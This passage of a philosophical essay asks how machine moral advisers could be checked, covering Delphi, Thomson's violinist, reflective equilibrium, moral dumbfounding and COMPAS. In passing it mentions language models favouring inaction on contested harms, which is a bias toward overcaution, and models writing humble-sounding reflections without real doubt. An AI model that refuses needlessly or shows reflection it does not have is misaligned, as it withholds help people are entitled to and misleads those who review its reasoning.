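Delphi's developers measured how often it agreed with the majority, which is easy to do but treats the majority as infallible. Checking agreement with experts requires some way to recognise an expert. A perfect score on easy cases is reassuring, but a system could get it by using a shortcut that fails on hard cases, where people most want advice.

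A better measure might be how often people come to accept a verdict after thinking about it longer and hearing the objections. Measuring this could take decades, and it relies on reflection to decide which verdicts were right. A reliabilist can therefore say that a judge who never reflects might be trustworthy, but other people would have to reflect to find out.

### Checking an analogy: the violinist

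In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published an analogy that people have been checking ever since. You wake up in bed next to a famous violinist, who is unconscious and has a fatal kidney ailment. Only you have the right blood type to help, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and connected his circulation to your kidneys. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you disconnect him now. Thomson expected readers to agree that you may disconnect him.

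She challenged the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus is a person and every person has a right to life. She granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person.

| The violinist | Pregnancy |
|---|---|
| He is a person with a right to life | The fetus is a person with a right to life |
| He needs your kidneys for nine months | It needs the woman's body for nine months |
| He will die if you disconnect him | It will die if she ends the pregnancy |
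| You did not agree to the connection | She did not agree to the pregnancy |
| You may disconnect him | (the conclusion to be tested) |

A program like MoralDM could fill in the last cell. Checking the result requires looking for differences the table leaves out and asking whether they matter.

The fourth row fits pregnancy after rape much better than pregnancy after voluntary sex, and some critics argue that a woman who took the risk is responsible for the fetus's need. Thomson tested this argument with another case, in which seeds drift through the air like pollen and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. You want none of them, so you cover your windows with the best mesh available, but one screen has a flaw and a seed gets in. Thomson thought the resulting person would have no right to stay in your house, even though you knew the risk when you opened the window.

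National Catholic Register's *Abortion and the Violinist* proposes two further differences. The first is that you are defending yourself against a kidnapping, whereas a developing child assaults nobody. We can test this by supposing that a hospital connected you to the violinist by mistake. If you may still disconnect him, the kidnapping was not what made disconnecting him permissible.

The second difference is that the violinist dies of his kidney ailment, not of the disconnection. Many people who would accept pulling out a tube would hesitate if you could free yourself only by stabbing him, so this difference seems to matter. If it does, the analogy supports ending a pregnancy by withdrawing the woman's support better than it supports methods that kill the fetus directly.

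Checking the analogy also changes the principle. If you may disconnect the violinist, his right to life can't be a right to whatever he needs to survive. Thomson concluded that it is a right not to be killed unjustly, which does not by itself include a right to use somebody else's body. She added that if he needed your kidneys for only an hour, it would be indecent to refuse, though he would still have no right to them.

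A reader who is very sure of the original principle can instead conclude that you must stay connected. After half a century of checking, people still disagree, but they have identified what they disagree about, such as responsibility for the need and the difference between killing and letting die.

### Reflective equilibrium

This movement between cases and principles is the method of reflective equilibrium, which began as an answer to a question about induction. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman introduced it in 1955, though not under that name. He held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. If a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but did not think the circularity was vicious.

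Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, he began with considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. Even the firmest of these, such as the judgement that racial discrimination is wrong, are only provisionally fixed.

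In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, people find principles that match the judgements they already have and make only small corrections. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could complete this, and Rawls compared his theory of justice with only a few alternatives.

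### Can prejudices be coherent?

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. If he is right, making such beliefs consistent may still leave them false.

A Victorian opponent of votes for women might judge that women should stay out of politics. His judgement agrees with his principle that only people who understand public affairs should vote, and with his observation that few of the women he knows take any interest in public affairs.

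Defenders of the method reply that this man has reached only a narrow equilibrium. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody could learn women's nature from how they behaved under existing laws and upbringing. If Mill was right, the man's induction relied on evidence that the exclusion of women had helped to create. Anyone who takes this seriously has to revise some part of their view. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues more generally that background theories and other people's beliefs can remove prejudice from considered judgements.

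The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that any filter meant to keep prejudices out from the start would need its own moral criteria, which might conflict with the conclusions people reach after considering everything. The method also doesn't oblige anyone to accept another person's conclusions. T. M. Scanlon recommends finding out where two people's reflections diverged and asking who made the better decision at that point.

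Other critics complain that a method which can absorb any objection is almost empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but he says it does rule out declaring in advance that any class of moral judgements is beyond revision or doesn't count.

These replies show that wide reflection can expose a prejudice, but not that it will. Mill's opponents could read his book, yet British women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928. The method is better at detecting error than at establishing truth. A conflict between a person's judgements and principles means that at least one of them needs revising, but they may all agree and still be wrong.

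### How well do people check?

The argument also holds only if reflection works. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues tested this with stories about offensive acts that seemed to harm nobody. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have protected sex once while travelling abroad and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention the danger of inbreeding, remember the contraception, and look for another reason. Often they end by saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

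*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the original experiment, in which University of Virginia students also heard a story about cannibalism. The researchers invited them to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to sign away their souls. For comparison, the students discussed the Heinz dilemma, which the researchers expected would lead them to weigh reasons on both sides.

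The evidence for moral dumbfounding is disputed. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) notes that direct evidence had until then come from a single study. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) re-examined the best-known story and questioned the standard interpretation. Some critics think people are applying moral principles, and others think they still perceive some harm in the act. *Just wrong?* has since reported dumbfounding in three samples, one Chinese, one Indian and one drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. It also cites research in which perceived harm could not adequately explain the effect.

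Even if the effect is real, keeping the verdict may be reasonable. A person who loses an argument with a clever salesman can be right not to buy. She may have a good reason she can't put into words, and reflective equilibrium allows a firm judgement to count against an argument. But she can't tell such a reason from a prejudice by how sure she feels.

Training in philosophy does not seem to solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This raises a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher's principles and judgements could agree only because both depended on which case she read first.

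A later study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), also varied the wording. One of its problems was based on a well-known choice between ways of fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. The same certain outcome can be described as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. Philosophers were as susceptible to such changes as other academics. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think of other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the findings about order.

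A rule against trusting anyone who checks badly would therefore exclude most people, including most moral philosophers. It is fairer to compare a system's checking with the checking people actually do. These experiments tested a few minutes of private reflection, which may be reflection at its weakest. Haidt himself thought that people change their moral views more often because of what others say than through solitary reasoning.

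### Checks from outside

A losing party can appeal a judge's decision, other judges review it, and a legislature can change the law, so courts do not rely on the judge's self-criticism. Reflection may be necessary somewhere in the process, but not necessarily in the system that gives the first verdict. A program that never reconsiders anything could still be useful in a hospital where an ethics committee examines its recommendations.

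A second program could also do the checking, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| They disagree | 32 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 17% |

The pair with shared mistakes looks better to an observer without an answer key, because they disagree only eight times, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Language models learn from similar text and often receive similar fine-tuning, so they probably share many mistakes. Different models tended to have difficulty with the same grid puzzles, and there was less overlap between the puzzles that were hard for models and those that were hard for people. If the same is true in ethics, a person would often be a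 more independent check on a model than another model would.

An outside check also requires someone who knows the relevant facts and has the power to change the outcome. Ethics committees and appeal courts can meet these conditions. A person who asks a chatbot late at night whether to report a colleague usually has no one to review the answer. People also often follow such advice whether or not it comes with reasons. The case for self-checking is strongest in situations like this.

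### Wise machines

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue for building more of the checking into the system. They focus on problems that no calculation can solve, for instance because the values have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes.

In one of their examples, a mother, Willa, has children who are quarrelling about money. She has rules of thumb, such as putting family relationships first, and memories of similar quarrels. These can conflict, just as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost". On top of these, Willa therefore needs a second set of skills for finding missing facts, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. For example, if one child is exploiting the other, her usual advice to compromise is probably wrong.

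Johnson and colleagues use the term perspectival metacognition for skills such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, asking for other points of view and balancing people's interests. Most tests of self-monitoring in language models compare a model's confidence with the right answer. They can't measure perspectival metacognition, because it is meant for questions on which several reasonable standpoints conflict and there is no answer key.

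They doubt that ordinary training will teach it, because training usually scores a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. They suggest rewarding a model only when it chooses both a suitable strategy and a suitable answer. Human raters could then test the model by scoring its reflections on detailed new dilemmas.

These proposals come from an opinion article, and it is unclear whether they would work. A model might learn to write humble sentences without doubting its conclusions, much as models readily produce the language of Kohlberg's highest stages.

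Raters may also disagree about what is wise. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as one strategy, leaning towards inaction when an action might be harmful by one of several conflicting standards. Cheung and colleagues treated a similar preference as a bias when they found it in language models. Johnson and colleagues would have the system regulate this preference by learning what the conflicting views are and avoiding overconfidence. But a rater who sees only the advice to do nothing may not be able to tell whether it reflects wisdom or habit.

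They also don't expect self-checking to be enough. They want AI systems to work within institutions that can channel conflicting interests, and they recommend introducing them slowly, because no test can replace experience in the real world.

### Who can recognise good reflection?

Anyone who rewards a machine for reflecting well needs some idea of what good reflection is. Wei Dai, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), worries that hardly anyone is working on this question, which belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy. Dai thinks it may matter a great deal whether future AI systems are competent philosophers. He came to the subject through questions about foundations, from science to probability to decision theory, and reported little progress after about ten years of interest in it.

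Dai was not reassured by the views of four people he knows who think about AI safety. One expects that humans whose minds have been copied into computers will be able to deal with the philosophical questions. Another has an unpublished idea and is fairly sure it will work. The third keeps the problem in the back of their mind, and the fourth considers it important but is better suited to other work.

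One commenter replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He thought people learn more about philosophy by building institutions and seeing what fails. Dai asked which philosophical questions this had clarified. The commenter answered that founding a company and debating people had taught him about his own values, among other things.

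Practical experience can correct someone who misjudges what he wants or what a policy will do, but it is less clear how it would correct mistaken beliefs about what is fair. A company may prosper because its founder treats people badly, and he would then learn the wrong lesson from its success.

The commenter also suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and Dai accepts that this is possible. The problem would still remain because, as another participant pointed out, people would then have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing such questions to systems more intelligent than themselves.

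We can still recognise some bad reflection without a complete theory of good reflection. It is a fault for a judge to contradict itself when a question is reworded, or to ignore an objection. We can use these minimum standards to reject a moral judge, but not to decide which of two judges that meet them to believe.

### When past verdicts were wrong

A model that learns from a prejudiced population learns its prejudices, as Delphi's critics pointed out. A Delphi trained on the opinions of 1860 would have learnt that women should not vote.

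However, nineteenth-century writing also included Mill's arguments, as well as principles that many of his opponents accepted, such as the principle that taxpayers should have a say in how the government spends their taxes. A system that looked for conflicts between accepted principles and accepted verdicts might have found that this principle applied to women who paid taxes. One that weighted opinions by how common they were would probably have reproduced the majority view.

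Predicting moral change from past trends relies on the assumption that the direction of change will stay the same. A system given opinions from many decades might predict that attitudes to some group will continue to become more tolerant, but opinion has sometimes become crueller. Even a correct forecast of what people will think in 2080 would not show that they will be right.

Johnson and colleagues raise the same problem about the present. They ask why anyone should assume that today's values are the right ones, given how much values have changed even in recent history. Building today's values into AI systems as the correct ones may hold back further moral progress. They would prefer people and machines to keep revising their judgements and principles together, in a shared version of reflective equilibrium.

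Ratti's objection is different and concerns the people being judged. Every learning system relies on the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones, which is harmless when the cases are stretches of DNA. But people evaluate their own past and may decide not to repeat it. COMPAS estimates what a defendant will do from what similar people did. Ratti argues that this leaves out the defendant's evaluation of his own past and treats his future as settled. A court could consider, for example, whether poverty led him to the crime, whether he regrets it, and whether his plans are sincere.

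Most critics of such programs ask developers to choose better data or a fairer measure. Ratti thinks this can't remove the problem, because no choice of data changes the assumption that the past is the right basis for judging a person. In his view, anyone who wants people to have an open future should avoid machine learning altogether for some decisions.

This may overstate the assumption behind the programs, which is that patterns across many people will persist. Any one person can still change. If the records include many people who reformed after finding work, a program can predict reform for a defendant who has found a job. Human judges also rely on a defendant's record, perhaps less accurately.

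But part of the objection still holds. A program could treat regret as one more factor that makes reoffending less likely, based on how people who expressed regret had behaved. It would not assess whether this defendant understood what was wrong with his act or deserved another chance. A parole board can ask him, and he can dispute its view of him before it decides.
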